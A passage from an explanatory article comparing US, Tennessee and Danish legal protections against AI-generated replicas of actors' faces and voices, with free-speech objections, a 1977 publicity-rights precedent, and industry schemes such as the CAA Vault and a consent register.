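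A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it gave Cranston no claim against OpenAI's users and wouldn't help Clooney against whoever made the Obama videos. The 2023 terms also didn't stop a studio from training a model on its old films.

### Laws against a stranger's fake

US federal law gives people no general right to control replicas of their face and voice. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers only intimate images, including AI fakes, so it wouldn't apply to a fake video of Tom Cruise in a fist fight. It requires platforms to remove the images it covers within 48 hours of a valid request.

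The NO FAKES Act would create a general right. Senators first introduced it in 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025. SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI jointly endorsed it that October, but it doesn't appear to have passed since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Tennessee already has a law of this kind, the ELVIS Act. Denmark's government has proposed amending copyright law to protect everyone's appearance and voice. The table uses the 2025 texts of the American bill and the Danish proposal.

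| | NO FAKES Act | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Danish proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | In force since 1 July 2024 | Draft published in summer 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |
| Liable for a fake | Anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica | Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised likeness or voice available | Anyone who shares a realistic imitation publicly without consent |
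| Toolmakers | Liable if the tool is designed mainly to copy specific people without permission | Liable if the tool's main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission | No separate rule |
| Takedown | Platforms must remove the fake and matching copies after a notice | No notice system | The person can demand removal; EU rules on platforms apply |
| Satire | Exempt | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it | Exempt, unless it is misinformation that seriously endangers others' rights or interests |

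The two American texts would probably spare the makers of general video generators such as Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0, which can copy an actor but weren't mainly designed to. OpenAI would still have had a takedown duty under the federal bill because it also ran an app where people shared the clips. A company that sells only the generator could avoid even that duty. This makes OpenAI's support for the bill less surprising, although the company may also believe in it.

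It is unclear whether platforms are liable under Tennessee's law for what users post. Section 230, a federal statute, protects them from most claims over users' posts, but not from intellectual property claims. Appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The NO FAKES Act would settle this by defining its new right as intellectual property.

The federal bill would also limit an adult's licence for a replica to ten years at a time and require a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the replica's uses. This would prevent a 25-year-old actor from signing away her likeness for life, a protection that neither union rules nor a sympathetic director can guarantee.

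The Danish draft has the simplest rule for victims, who wouldn't need to be famous or show that anyone made money from the fake. But it targets sharing a fake, not making one privately, and a Danish right is hard to enforce against an anonymous account in another country.

### The free-speech argument

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and one of the strongest critics of the NO FAKES Act, objects that a platform facing damages for every fake it leaves up will remove lawful videos too, since it faces almost no penalty for wrongly deleting a joke. Requiring platforms to find matching copies makes this worse, because software can match a clip but can't detect whether a new caption has turned it into criticism. The group also fears that rich and powerful people would use the law against satire.

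Supporters point to the exemptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, and to penalties for knowingly false notices. But the critics have the better argument on takedowns, because the exemptions protect a satirist who gets to court but do less for someone whose topical joke disappears for a month. Letting the maker object and have the clip restored quickly, as American copyright law does, would address much of the critics' concern.

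Courts have taken similar objections seriously. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the creator of a parody Kamala Harris ad challenged it. The law restricted political speech, which gets the strongest protection, so the ruling is a weaker guide to how courts would treat fake film scenes.

The best precedent for actors is a 1977 Supreme Court case about a television station that filmed and broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment didn't excuse the station from a state publicity claim, because broadcasting the whole act threatened the performer's ability to earn a living from it. An AI copy of Tom Cruise in a new action film would pose a comparable threat. A ten-second joke usually wouldn't, though it may still be embarrassing or false.

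### Vaults, trademarks and a register

Since 2023, the talent agency CAA has been building the CAA Vault, which stores scans of clients' faces and bodies and recordings of their voices. The agency says the clients own the material and decide who may use it. The vault offers producers a good scan and someone who can negotiate the terms. It also gives actors an authorised original to compare with a fake, and some bargaining power if a studio asks for its own scan.

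The agency earns commission on what its clients are paid, so it gains when producers license likenesses through it and loses when anyone can make them for free. It also co-hosted the Venice forum, and one of its leaders, Bryan Lourd, is Clooney's long-time agent. None of this makes its criticism of Sora 2 wrong, and its clients share its financial interest. But an agency with a vault has reason to prefer a market in controlled replicas to Gyllenhaal's position that she doesn't want to work that way at all.

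Other schemes are open to people without a powerful agent. Ethovox, a company owned and managed by voice actors, agreed to SAG-AFTRA's AI rules in 2024 for a model built from licensed voices. The union told members that those who took part would be protected and paid fairly, and acknowledged that not all of them would want to. YouTube lets creators submit an identity document and a video of their face, then searches new uploads for copies and lets them request removal. Matthew McConaughey has registered trademarks on short clips of himself, including one of his catchphrase, "Alright, alright, alright". Many actors, especially those in minor roles, may be unable to get such trademarks, according to Duke University.

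Clooney has backed the Human Consent Standard, a public register from RSL Media, a non-profit co-founded by Cate Blanchett. Tom Hanks and Meryl Streep also supported the standard's launch in 2026. People use the register to record, in a form that software can read, whether AI companies may use their likeness freely, on certain terms or not at all. This suits Clooney's distrust of governments and technology owners, but it relies on those owners to check the register and obey it, and someone running an open model at home can ignore it.

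A register could still help an actor in court. Under both Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES Act, liability depends on what the person behind a fake knew about permission. A company that had checked a public record of Clooney's refusal, or had deliberately avoided checking, would find it harder to claim it thought he had agreed.
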